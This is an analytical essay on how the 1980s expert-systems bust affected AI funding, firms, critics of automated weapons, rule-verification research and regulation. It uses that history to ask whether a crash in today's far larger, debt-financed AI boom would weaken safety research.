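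Layoffs could help or harm safety research. One participant in the debate suggested that some laid-off AI researchers might move into safety. Remmelt worries about those who stay in AI. With cheap chips and no pressure to ship chatbots, they might follow their curiosity to new designs that need less data and computing, and so restart the progress that the crash had interrupted. Leicht thinks many of the best people work on AI out of conviction and would not leave.

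The sharpest disagreement is about politics. Todd and Leicht think governments act on AI when it seems to be advancing fast, so rules should be easier to pass in a boom. Remmelt and Merchant think a bust is the better time, because companies defeat rules when they are rich. Both sides could be right about different laws. A crash might make it easier to pass rules on mergers, data, layoffs and bailouts, because these need only public anger. It might also make it harder to pass rules on catastrophic risk, because lawmakers would have to believe that AI is about to become much more powerful.

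## What the 1980s bust cut and what it spared

How badly a crash would hurt safety research depends partly on how far the damage spreads beyond the companies investors abandon. In the 1980s the damage spread unevenly. The leading maker of Lisp machines lost more than half its staff. DARPA cut its AI spending by about a third, then restored much of it. AI software companies more than doubled their revenue over five years but still lost money.

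### Public money

According to Roland's *Strategic Computing* (2002), DARPA spent just over $1 billion on the programme of that name between 1983 and 1993. AI research was only one part of the programme, which also funded chips, military applications and parallel computers, machines in which many processors work on a problem at once. The table gives budgets in millions of dollars. Its middle column covers AI and robotics at DARPA's computing office, both inside and outside Strategic Computing.

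| Year | Strategic Computing | AI and robotics | Expert systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 68 | – | – |
| 1986 | 104 | – | 3.6 |
| 1987 | 102 | 47 | – |
| 1988 | 132 | – | 5.2 |
| 1989 | – | under 31 | – |
| 1990 | under 100 | – | 3.0 |

The 1986 budget cuts had little to do with AI. In December 1985 President Reagan signed a law that forced automatic cuts across the federal budget, and between January and July DARPA's computing budget fell 31%, from $244.5 million to $169.4 million. The parallel computer programme lost more than a third of its funding, but Strategic Computing's AI research lost only 8% and by 1987 had more money than before the cuts.

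The cuts to AI itself began when Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in September 1987. His predecessor, the AI researcher Saul Amarel, had steadily raised the budget for expert systems. Schwartz thought machine intelligence was possible, but that existing methods broke down as problems grew and that money alone would not produce the missing ideas. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon presented figures on their progress in speech, language and autonomous driving, he replied that he saw no new ideas. He was hardest on expert systems, because he thought each one relied on clever programming for its own subject and DARPA would never get the general-purpose tools it was paying for.

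By 1989 the budget for AI and robotics had fallen by about a third. Funding for expert systems fell by more than 40% between 1988 and 1990, though most of that cut reversed two years of growth.

Craig Fields, the senior DARPA official who had recruited Schwartz, pressed him to cut further. But Robert Simpson, who managed AI projects at the agency, collected more than eighty examples of working or prototype AI systems and persuaded Fields to restore much of the basic AI budget for 1991. Barry Boehm, who replaced Schwartz in November 1989, had also doubted AI, but he increased funding again after leading researchers convinced him that the field could not survive without DARPA. The deep cuts lasted two or three years.

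Even at the worst point, Schwartz increased funding for speech recognition and for Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving van, and started new work on neural networks and machine learning. Since total funding was shrinking, the other projects must have lost more than a third on average.

Speech recognition had an advantage over expert systems because anyone could measure its accuracy, so even an official who doubted AI in general could see the error rate fall. Researchers divided spoken English into 48 sounds plus silence, and used a statistical method called the hidden Markov model to estimate which sound each stretch of a recording contained. To distinguish words that sound the same, such as "right" and "write", the programs also used counts of which words tend to follow one another, since "turn right" is far more common than "turn write". From the late 1980s DARPA gave every laboratory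 the same speech samples and compared the results at annual meetings. By autumn 1989 a program called Sphinx could recognize a thousand-word vocabulary from any speaker with 94% accuracy, at close to the speed of speech.

High-performance numerical computing eventually gained the most, though the shift took several years. Schwartz favoured parallel computers but had little money for them, and the budget for developing them stayed at around $20 million. The large increase came from a government-wide initiative that became law in December 1991. For 1992 the White House requested $638 million for high-performance computing, $149 million more than the year before, and $49 million of the increase was for DARPA. But the machines were hard to program, and in 1993 Congress's auditors criticized DARPA for neglecting software and for buying mainly from two makers. One of the two, Thinking Machines,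 filed for bankruptcy the next year.

Japan's Fifth Generation project ran its full ten years. According to KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, an online history, the final results it presented in 1992 were research prototypes in logic programming and parallel computing, not commercial products. Phillips collected explanations for the disappointment, including overly high expectations and a lack of enthusiasm among Japanese researchers. Strategic Computing, the American response to the project, ended quietly in June 1993.

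### The firms

Makers of Lisp machines declined early and sharply. Symbolics laid off 225 of its 640 workers in May 1988, according to newspaper figures that KubeDojo cites. It had once employed more than 1,000. A decade later, Phillips found that all of the Gang of Four shell makers had survived in some form, but none by selling general tools for building expert systems.

| Firm | Low point | Afterwards |
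|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | Lost $24.8 million in nine months on revenue of $65.2 million (1988) | Back in profit by early 1990 while moving from hardware into software |
| Teknowledge | Lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million (1988) | Merged with American Cimflex, a maker of factory computer systems; profitable by the end of 1994 |
| IntelliCorp | Made its last profit in 1989; a $34 million sale of the company fell through in 1991 | Moved into business planning software |
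| Inference | Depended on consulting for all its profit from 1988 to 1990 | Went public in 1995 with software for call centres |
| Carnegie Group | Made no profit up to 1989; lost its defence business, 40% of revenue, in 1992 | Logica, a British firm, bought it for $35 million in 1998 |

DARPA's retreat hurt some of these firms, but it cannot have been Teknowledge's main problem. In October 1986 a DARPA manager requested $5.4 million to continue the company's research for two years. Spread evenly, that is $2.7 million a year, or about a fifth of Teknowledge's 1988 revenue. The firm's $10 million loss came while the contract was still running. General Motors, one of Teknowledge's largest investors, insisted on C, a more common language than Lisp, but the contract did not cover translating the software.

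Inference's founders, by contrast, had no strong ties to the leading university laboratories and found DARPA work hard to get, so they looked for private customers early. They built a system for American Express that advised on whether to approve credit card purchases. Phillips thinks this helped Inference survive the loss of government funding. Relying on defence work remained risky well after DARPA's cuts. Carnegie Group had made a profit for eight quarters in a row by 1992, but then it lost its defence work and had to lay off a fifth of its staff.

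The market as a whole kept growing during the bust. *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a survey by a Cutter Information Corp. trade newsletter, estimated that American makers of expert system tools took in $88 million in 1988 and $105 million in 1989, including consulting. The newsletter called its method "less than scientific", and several vendors had been reluctant to give it figures. It reported that many small vendors had disappeared and that the winners were now firms whose tools ran on mainframes, the large central computers where companies kept their data. Sales of these tools had doubled in a year, and the newsletter declared that the AI winter was over.

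The newsletter was right about sales but wrong about profits. The US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, which covers the years up to about 1993, found that AI vendors' revenue had more than doubled since 1988. But four large public vendors lost a combined $106 million on sales of $473 million over those years. A separate group of survey respondents made a profit in only one year out of four, largely because the mainframe business collapsed. The newsletter had expected Aion, the leading seller of mainframe tools, to pass $30 million in sales by the end of 1990. Aion merged with its main rival in 1992.

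Growth also fell well short of what the industry's supporters expected. Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, who saw a "second wave" of expert systems coming as special-purpose workstations declined, forecast growth of more than 30% a year well into the 1990s. Actual growth was a doubling over five years, or about 15% a year.

### Researchers and the name "AI"

Attendance at AI conferences fell for years after 1986, but the decline probably exaggerates the loss of researchers. By the mid-1980s the main American conference had begun to feel like a trade show, and many of the people who stopped coming would have been there to buy or sell.

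Some researchers left the firms and returned to universities. Richard Fikes, who led DARPA-funded research at IntelliCorp, moved to Stanford in October 1987, just as Schwartz's reviews began, because he wanted steadier funding. The colleagues he left behind each worked on their own piece of the company's new tool, and Roland writes that nobody made the pieces fit together. Strategic Computing had also trained people who could work elsewhere. In 1988 DARPA estimated that the programme had helped about 100 students earn doctorates in computer science and 120 earn master's degrees.

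AI fared better in teaching than in research prestige. According to Haigh's history in Communications of the ACM, the standard American computer science curriculum treated AI as an elective in 1978. The 1991 version, published well into the bust, made AI and robotics one of ten subjects for every student, although with only nine hours of lectures. The Turing Award, computing's highest honour, went to two AI researchers in 1994 and then to none for work in AI until after 2010.

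Meanwhile people stopped using the old names. In early 1990 Cutter Information Corp. predicted that by the end of the year almost everyone would say "knowledge-based systems" instead of "expert systems". It thought the new term was more accurate because few of the programs had ever acted as experts. DARPA's unpublished 1989 plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing dropped machine intelligence as a separate level of the programme and put it under "software". The Commerce Department wrote that AI had partly lost its identity as a product, and proposed a new name, the "Knowledge Automation Industry".

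Neural network researchers gained more in standing than in sales from the decline of expert systems. In 1988 DARPA proposed an eight-year, $390 million programme on neural networks, according to *Military Funding*, a college course page. The director of one of the agency's offices announced, "The future of machine intelligence is not AI". If fully funded, the programme would have averaged almost $49 million a year, more than the agency's computing office had spent on all AI and robotics in 1987. But the market remained small. In 1993 vendors of neural networks sold about $26 million worth, against $150 million for vendors of knowledge-based systems. Banks were using the networks to detect fraud, and brokers were using them to predict share prices.

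### The systems already in use

The boom left behind many working programs. In *Early Expert-Systems* (1995), the business researcher T. Grandon Gill followed up some of the first. By then, he notes, a market once forecast at $4 billion had turned out to be about a tenth of that size, and large companies had reduced or ended their commitment to the technology. Companies had stopped using most of these early systems between 1987 and 1992, but about a third were still thriving.

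Gill concluded that many systems were short-lived because users had not accepted them, the developers had left, the handover from building to maintenance had gone badly, or the company's priorities had changed, rather than because the systems performed poorly or failed to pay off. This goes against the idea that the bust only eliminated programs that didn't work.

The technology still contributed to some of these management problems. XCON, the program that configured DEC's computers, had more than 6,200 rules by 1988, and its maintainers expected about half of them to change every year. If a company lost the people who understood such a program, the program would soon have given out-of-date answers.

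Some military systems lasted because their users had helped to shape them. One was FRESH, an expert system that tracked the readiness of the US Navy's ships in the Pacific. By 1987 it could do in ninety minutes what took the fleet's staff about fifteen hours, and the navy later made it part of a larger command system. DART, a planning tool from the later years of Strategic Computing, scheduled the transport of American troops and equipment from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. The Commerce Department repeats a claim that DART alone more than repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. That claim is hard to check and dates from a time when AI's supporters were trying to protect its budget.

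In business, rules survived mostly as components of other programs. A bank, for example, can keep its lending policy as a list of if-then rules, separate from its main program. When an application arrives, the main program sends the details to a rule engine, which applies the rules and returns a decision. If the policy changes, someone can edit the list without changing the main program. Expert systems had the same division between knowledge base and inference engine, but they were also promoted as replacements for experts.

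To work this way, the engine had to run on the same computers as everything else. NASA wanted to use Inference's tool for the space shuttle, but the tool ran on a Lisp machine and NASA needed one for ordinary computers, so it wrote its own version, CLIPS, and licensed it cheaply. Phillips found CLIPS in wide use in 1999. Neuron Data, which had never depended on Lisp, began designing its tools to run inside other companies' software, and by 1999 it was selling "business rules". Large companies also built many systems for themselves. The Commerce Department estimated the North American market for knowledge-based systems at $350 million in 1993, and almost half of that was companies' own development work, which vendors' sales did not include.

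### Which losses came first and how long they lasted

The commercial failures began only months before DARPA's cuts to AI. Lisp machine makers and several tool vendors were already failing in 1987, and Roland traces the pressure on DARPA's programmes to the collapse of the Lisp machine market and the slow progress of startups such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. Schwartz had his own objections to AI, but the failures made them easier to act on.

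Public money also recovered faster than the industry did. The *Critical Technology Assessment* found that spending on American AI research had stayed just above $200 million a year since 1990, with the federal government paying for three-quarters of it. Vendors, meanwhile, were still losing money in 1993. The name "AI" took longest to recover, and its use in books was still declining in 2010. Judging the field by mentions of AI would therefore overstate the damage to research. The Commerce Department could not measure the research that large companies did for themselves, but estimated it at between $50 million and $100 million a year.

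Although the totals held steady, the department reported that basic research was shrinking relative to applied work, because defence officials wanted results while their budgets were falling. Pilot's Associate, a Strategic Computing project to give fighter pilots an expert adviser in the cockpit, impressed observers in a 1988 demonstration. DARPA then ordered the air force to stop experimenting and deliver a finished product on existing computers. An air force scientist on the project considered the result a failure, and it never went into service.

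The projects that kept their funding usually had either a score that an outsider could check, as speech recognition did, or a customer who wanted the result, as the navy wanted FRESH. DARPA's autonomous land vehicle had neither. Its first phase cost more than $13 million, and the vehicle passed its final driving tests, but the army had no use for robot vehicles at the time. One officer complained that it was an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white, although it was only a research vehicle. DARPA cancelled it in April 1988. Three years later, after the Gulf War made officials keen on unmanned weapons, the agency started a new robot vehicle programme, which the army helped to fund.

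## What became of safety concerns in the 1980s

During the expert systems boom, hardly anyone had a job that would now count as AI safety. Some computer scientists opposed the use of AI in nuclear weapons, engineers looked for faults in rule-based programs, and a few lawyers and regulators asked who should be responsible for the programs' mistakes. Most AI researchers worried about the future of their own field. In a 1984 discussion that he published with colleagues, Drew McDermott spoke of "deep unease" among people who had been in AI for more than about four years. They feared that expectations were too high and would end in disaster for the field.

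### The campaign against automated warfare

The best-organised critics belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which began in 1981 as a mailing list about nuclear war at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces its early history through archives and interviews with seven leading members. The first members came mainly from Xerox and Stanford. Computer scientists knew the Xerox centre as a place to do research without military money, and its managers neither supported the campaign nor threatened participants. Members' dues and foundation grants funded CPSR, so neither DARPA nor the AI companies could cut off its income. But one major computing conference refused the group a booth, and some members lost opportunities by speaking out because the Pentagon funded so much of the field's research.

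In 1984 three of CPSR's leaders, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, criticised Strategic Computing, DARPA's AI programme, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They made the same case in an article that *Computers and People* (1985) reprinted from *Communications of the ACM*. They objected to letting programs make critical decisions, though they accepted that AI was an important technology and did not oppose military projects as such.

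DARPA's planners had argued that faster weapons were forcing armies to rely on computers, and that people could not keep up without better machines. They thought battle was becoming too unpredictable for computers with fixed logic, so they wanted programs that could adapt. They expected defence against nuclear missiles to rely almost entirely on automated systems.

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman replied that programs fail in these conditions because any program responds sensibly only to a limited range of situations. American missile-warning computers had already falsely reported attacks because of a rising moon, a flock of geese, a failing chip and a training tape that an operator had put on the wrong drive. Each time, people with common sense had time to notice the mistake. The critics doubted that anyone could write this common sense down. Someone who gives a friend directions to their house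 does not mention fallen trees, accidents or flat tyres. If the friend runs into one of these, they will draw on years of experience, and nobody can say beforehand which part of it will matter. Expert systems had less common sense than a small child, yet DARPA proposed to use their successors in the situations that most required it.

The article also quoted an exchange in the Senate. Officials had acknowledged that lasers meant to hit Soviet missiles soon after launch might have to fire before the White House could make a decision. Joseph Biden, then a senator, asked about the president making a mistake. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, answered, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake."

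Other critics extended the argument beyond DARPA's programme. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist and CPSR's president in 1989, warned in Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* that expert systems isolate specialists from the unforeseen consequences of their own decisions. An Edinburgh critic applied the point in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* to Europe, where new missiles on each side were within eight minutes' flight of their targets. The essay also mentions proposals for automatic trains and for automatic safety controls at nuclear power stations.

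### Parnas and the missile shield

David Parnas was a harder critic to dismiss, because he had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft and had never objected to defence work before. In May 1985 he joined a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. The panel paid $1,000 a day, Parnas recalled in *SDI* (1988). He resigned on 28 June and submitted eight short essays, which he published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

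Parnas began by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. In most machinery, a small change in the input produces a small change in the result, so an engineer who has tested some cases can trust the ones in between. In software, a small change in the input can send the program down a different path, and a large program has too many paths for anyone to test them all. Programmers make software reliable by putting it into use and correcting the errors that appear. This was impossible for missile defence, because nobody could test the system under realistic conditions and the war would be over before anyone could repair it.

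Mathematical proof did not solve the problem either. A proof shows that a program matches its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, while SDI would need the largest piece of software anyone had attempted. The greater difficulty was that the specification would have to describe the enemy's warheads, decoys and tactics, which the enemy could change on the day of the battle. If its writers had failed to foresee something, a program proved to match it would still do the wrong thing.

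Parnas trusted rule-based AI even less than ordinary software. He wrote that the rules developers collected from specialists were inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate, and that developers dealt with each failure by adding another rule, until nobody could predict the program's behaviour. He also doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, which would leave SDI without experts whose rules a program could copy.

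Some of his colleagues thought he had given up too soon, and pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* that the panel existed to find such problems and try to solve them. John McCarthy of Stanford, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", disputed the argument itself, writing in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science prevented people from verifying even the most complex programs. In a letter at the end of July, McCarthy (1985) accused the critics of speaking beyond their competence to help the campaign against SDI.

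McCarthy was right about the principle, and researchers have since proved programs of many thousands of lines correct. But better proofs do not address Parnas's main objection, that nobody knew enough to write the specification. The government spent $22 billion on SDI over eight years, by Finn and DuPont's figure, but never built the shield, so there was no real test of Parnas's prediction.

The argument did receive attention. Four prominent computer scientists debated it at MIT in 1985, and the New York Times covered the event, according to Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*. The folder list in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)* shows that Jack Matlock of the National Security Council staff had Parnas's letter and essays in his files in September 1985.

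In December 1987 Congress passed a rule close to what the critics wanted. A section of that year's defence authorisation act barred federal agencies from supporting missile-defence systems that could fire on missiles early in their flight without a human decision. It is unclear how much credit the critics deserve, since senators had objected to the idea in 1984 without much prompting. The AI industry was failing at the time, but the rule's supporters were worried about who would start a nuclear war, which had little to do with the fortunes of AI companies.

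### How the campaign changed its subject

CPSR's membership peaked in 1988–89 at 3,100, in twenty-one chapters, then fell to 2,100 by 1991 and 1,800 by 1995. Finn and DuPont attribute the decline to causes other than the fall of the AI market, which happened around the same time. The group had formed to prevent a nuclear war, and the Cold War was ending. Many founders became less active, foundation grants dried up, and the executive director left when CPSR could not afford to replace him. Eric Roberts, its president in 1991, had already called its 1989 financial crisis the most serious in its history.

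The donor that rescued CPSR had a different cause, civil liberties online. In 1990 the newly founded Electronic Frontier Foundation gave CPSR $275,000, the largest donation it had ever received, and earmarked the money for that cause. CPSR had already worked on civil liberties, and its 1988 report on a national crime database helped persuade the FBI to drop a plan to track people's movements, including those of people not charged with a crime. CPSR argued in part that the database was too unreliable and would produce false matches, the same kind of argument it had made about missile warnings.

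Several founding members still thought the change was a mistake. Winograd complained that lawyers were producing most of the civil liberties work, and that he and most other members had no special knowledge of the subject. Jeff Johnson, a board member, wanted to revive the programme on reliability and risk because the military was still using computers in critical systems. They lost the argument, mainly because there was money for privacy work and little else. In 1994 CPSR helped launch the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which became a leading privacy group. CPSR shrank and closed in 2013.

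The programme that CPSR had opposed also shrank. DARPA's cuts limited military AI much more than the critics had, but for reasons unrelated to concerns about letting machines decide when to fire. When the Gulf War revived interest in unmanned weapons in 1991, CPSR was working on privacy and short of money.

### Checking rules for gaps and contradictions

The engineers who built expert systems worried about a more everyday problem. A large set of rules might contradict itself or have no answer for some cases. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, Stanford, 1982) described an early program for finding such faults automatically. It checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a program that advised doctors on chemotherapy. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe wanted the checker because even hundreds of test cases could not guarantee that a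 knowledge base was free of errors.

The checker gathered all the rules that set the same value in the same circumstances, found the facts on which they depended, and listed every combination of those facts. One set of rules decided the dose of Cytoxan, a cancer drug. It depended on whether the patient's blood counts were high enough to avoid reducing the dose, whether this was the first cycle of treatment, and whether it was the first cycle since significant radiation. That makes eight cases:

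| Blood counts | First cycle | First cycle since radiation | Rules that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Yes | Yes | 80 |
| Low | Yes | Yes | 667 and 67, with the same dose |
| Adequate | Yes | No | 76 |
| Low | Yes | No | None |
| Adequate | No | Yes | 82 |
| Low | No | Yes | 600 and 69, with different doses |
| Adequate | No | No | 76 |
| Low | No | No | None |

(Rule 76 is a default, which the program uses only if the blood counts are adequate and no other rule fits.)

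The rules in the sixth row contradict each other, because rule 600 gives 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface or the previous dose, whichever is lower, while rule 69 reduces the dose further for low blood counts. The fourth row is a gap, because no rule sets a dose for a patient with low counts in a first cycle and no recent radiation. The checker filled such gaps with a draft rule and left the dose blank for the cancer specialist. The duplicate rules in the second row do no harm unless someone changes one and not the other.

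Suwa and colleagues described the method's limits. Some combinations of facts make no medical sense, so a person had to judge each apparent gap. ONCOCIN treated every fact as certain, but in a program like MYCIN, which did not, an overlap between two rules was not necessarily an error. The checker could also combine only facts that the rules already mentioned. If nobody had thought to include a fact, no empty row would show that it was missing, so a checker of this kind could not have warned the air force about the moon.

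Most of the money came from people who needed the programs to work. The National Library of Medicine and the National Science Foundation paid for the ONCOCIN checker. Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues built a tool for users of Lockheed's expert system shell (*Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, 1987). It also found rules that led back to themselves and conclusions that no chain of rules could reach. NASA commissioned *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (1988) from John Rushby of the research institute SRI International.

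This work continued through the bust, probably because companies and governments were still using the programs. *A survey of tools for the validation and verification of knowledge-based systems* (1997) covers checking tools built between 1985 and 1995, and researchers were still holding workshops on the subject in 1997. *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, written by French, Culbert and Hamilton at NASA and IBM, describes rule-based systems as in general use in business and government. *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a review from the late 1990s by Tsai, Vishnuvajjala and Zhang, still stressed that failures could kill people.

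Over time the work of checking expert systems moved closer to ordinary software engineering. French and colleagues held that reliability came from disciplined programming and testing, as in any other software, and Lydiard treated the checks as part of general quality assurance. Engineers distinguished verification, which *Expert System Verification and Validation* defines as "building the system right", from validation, which asks whether it is the right system to build. The rule checkers did only verification. Parnas had thought validation impossible for missile defence, and it remained the harder problem everywhere. Little of the checking carried over to neural networks, because they contain no written rules to compare.

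### Regulators and lawyers

In medicine, a rule missing from an expert system could injure a patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a draft policy on medical software in 1987 and revised it in 1989. The FDA proposed to exempt programs whose advice a competent person would review before it affected a patient. This would have covered most medical expert systems, which advised doctors and left the decision to them. The exemption relied on the same protection that CPSR had wanted to keep in missile warning, a person with enough time and judgement to notice a mistake.

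The FDA never finalized the draft policy and withdrew it in 2005, when medical software had changed too much for the policy to fit. The draft had sat unfinished through the expert systems bust, the AI winter and the internet boom. Neither the booms nor the busts in investment seem to have hurried the agency.

Lawyers asked who should pay when an expert system gave bad advice. The candidates included the doctor, the seller, the knowledge engineer and the specialist who had supplied the rules. In American law, much depended on whether the system was a product or a service. Under strict liability, someone hurt by a defective product can often win damages without showing that the maker was careless, while someone hurt by bad professional advice usually has to prove carelessness. Expert systems fitted both descriptions because firms sold copies of a program and customers bought them for advice.

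Judges had little chance to settle the matter. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher strictly liable for a mushroom guide after two readers relied on it and became seriously ill. The court remarked in passing that it might treat software that failed to do what it was designed for differently.

According to *Expert System Verification and Validation*, fear of liability held back expert systems in medicine and tax. If so, the law restrained the technology without any new statute, though it is hard to separate this fear from customers' other reasons for staying away. Legal writing on the subject continued after the bust, and by 1992 lawyers were discussing unattended machines in general, including bank machines that lost a customer's deposit.

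### Machine ethics and superhuman machines

The question of what values a machine should have attracted less work than any of these. M. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science* who had taken part in the 1984 panel, raised it in *AI Magazine*. *A Question of Responsibility* (Waldrop, 1987) begins with Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people, require it to obey them unless that would cause harm, and let it protect itself only when the first two laws allow. Waldrop argued that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it, and that people should therefore choose those values deliberately. He called for a "theory and practice of machine ethics" and suggested starting with the work of Jaime Carbonell, whose programs reasoned with a ranked list of goals. A programmer might add ethical goals to such a list, though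 Waldrop thought they would be hard to define precisely.

Little came of the proposal for years. Wikipedia's *Machine ethics* article credits Waldrop with the first use of the term and says the subject was mostly confined to science fiction before the 21st century. In *Machine Ethics*, published in the same magazine twenty years after Waldrop's article, Anderson and Anderson (2007) were still explaining why the field was important. The bust was not a major cause of the delay, because nobody had been funding machine ethics in 1987 either.

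In March 1993, while AI vendors were still losing money, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge presented a more alarming idea in "The Coming Technological Singularity", a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He argued that a machine more intelligent than its makers could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, and progress would escape human control. He did not expect Asimov's laws to help, because he thought rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

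In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, and Vinge made his own prediction in a magazine in 1983, during the boom. Vinge based it largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which continued despite the failure of expert systems. A warning that relied on the success of rule-based programs would have been much harder to repeat in 1993.

### How much one case can show

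The expert systems collapse offers only limited evidence that a crash weakens safety work. The most visible group lost members and money after 1989, but its membership was still growing when the first Lisp machine companies failed in 1987. That timing fits the end of the Cold War better than the decline of the AI market. Research on rule checking grew while AI vendors were losing money. A single episode cannot fully separate the two causes, because the Cold War and the AI boom ended within about two years of each other and both had supported military spending on AI.

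The 1980s are also a poor test of the fear that a crash would discredit people who warn about AI. Critics then warned that AI was too unreliable to trust with weapons, and the collapse of expert systems made them look right. Todd and Leicht worry that a crash would discredit a different group, advocates who say that AI will soon be extremely powerful. Nobody comparable had much influence on policy in the 1980s, so there was no reputation to lose. The precedent is discouraging for campaigners who hope to gain from a crash, because the 1980s critics lost members and turned to a different subject even though events had supported them.

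In the 1980s, most of the money for studying the dangers of AI came from outside the industry, so the industry's collapse could not cut it off. Medical funders and NASA kept paying to find faults in systems that people used, whereas the agenda of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) changed when its donors changed. Safety research now depends far more on AI companies, and on donors who own shares in them, than any of this work did.

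## How closely today's AI boom resembles the 1980s one

Safety research has more to lose than it did in the 1980s, so it matters whether the present boom is likely to end the same way. In a 2026 AAAI paper, Senator sees the same pattern in both booms, with excited researchers, specialised hardware and a rush of corporate money all centred on one way of capturing knowledge. The most obvious difference is size, but the way companies are paying for the present boom may matter more.

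### Size

Senator counted one AAAI paper with a title mentioning large language models in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. Eight papers had "expert" or "expert system" in the title at the first AAAI conference in 1980, and nine did in 1982. The conference has grown enormously, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference. AAAI's separate conference for applications already in service stayed small, which makes it a fairer comparison. In 2025, four of its nine papers on deployed applications mentioned language models in their titles, compared with six of 30 that mentioned "expert" in 1989.

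Senator compares about $1 billion of investment in 1985 with more than $252 billion of corporate AI investment in 2024, a figure from Stanford University's AI Index. American consumer prices have roughly tripled since 1985, so the 1985 figure is worth about $3 billion today, and the 2024 figure is still about eighty times larger.

Spending has since risen steeply. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) adds up what five companies (Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) spend on buildings and equipment. Their total was about $97 billion in 2020. Five years later it had passed $400 billion, and he expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026. These figures do not continue the Stanford series, which counts acquisitions and purchases of company shares. They also include some spending on things other than AI, but they are the best guide to what the boom now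 costs.

| | 1980s | In 2026 dollars | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly investment | About $1 billion (1985) | $3 billion | Over $800 billion (capital spending of five companies, 2026) |
| Sales of specialised hardware | $200 million a year (Lisp machines, 1986) | $600 million | $115.8 billion in one quarter (Nvidia) |
| Sales of the technology itself | $74 million a year (expert systems, 1985) | $230 million | About $40 billion in twelve months (Anthropic alone) |
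| Money raised by leading startups | $72 million (four shell makers, by 1986) | $220 million | $93.5 billion (Anthropic's stock market listing alone) |

The whole Lisp machine industry sold about as much in a year, in today's money, as Nvidia now sells in twelve hours.

Today's boom is also far larger relative to the economy. Investment of $1 billion was about 0.02% of American output in 1985. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that data centre construction will average 3.6% of output a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms reached. That estimate includes many unfinished projects, some of which would stop in a bust.

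Spending by final customers is a better test of whether AI pays for itself than Nvidia's sales, which are a cost to everyone else in the boom. Anthropic's market value in November was roughly 40 times its sales over the previous year, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*, which puts those sales at about $40 billion, compared with about $4 billion in calendar year 2025. But $40 billion is only a twentieth of what the five big builders are spending in 2026. Expert systems had a similar gap in 1985, when sales were about a thirteenth of investment. Counting OpenAI and the AI services that the cloud companies sell would narrow today's gap but not close it.

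### Who pays and how much they borrow

Funding for AI in the 1980s came mainly from share sales, research contracts and large companies' own budgets, so shareholders and employees bore most of the losses. Until 2024 the hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres, also built mostly with their own money, using operating cash flow (the cash their existing businesses bring in after running costs).

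Epoch AI, a research group, fitted growth trends to the hyperscalers' accounts from spring 2023 to early 2026. Operating cash flow was growing by about 23% a year and capital spending by about 70%. Capital spending took up a third of operating cash flow in spring 2023 and, at those rates, would take up all of it by about the third quarter of 2026. The European Central Bank (ECB) found that free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, turned negative this year for most American hyperscalers, as Croucher (2026) reports in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*. Xu (2026), writing on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, names Microsoft as the only major exception.

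The hyperscalers are borrowing to cover the difference. They sold about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and sold more than that 2025 total in the first half of 2026, according to Chicago Booth (2026).

Bonds are the visible part of the debt behind the AI boom. A hyperscaler can also sign a long lease on a data centre that someone else has yet to build. The builder borrows from banks, bond investors or private lenders, who rely on the promised rent. American accounting rules let the tenant leave the lease off its balance sheet until the building is in use. The full debt for Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana also does not appear in Meta's accounts, because the investment firm Blue Owl owns 80% of the venture that built it.

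The ECB estimated that eight companies, the five big builders plus Nvidia, Broadcom and Anthropic, had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter of 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that this is well above the liabilities on their books. The Federal Reserve, which looked at seven companies and used a different method, estimated more than $3 trillion.

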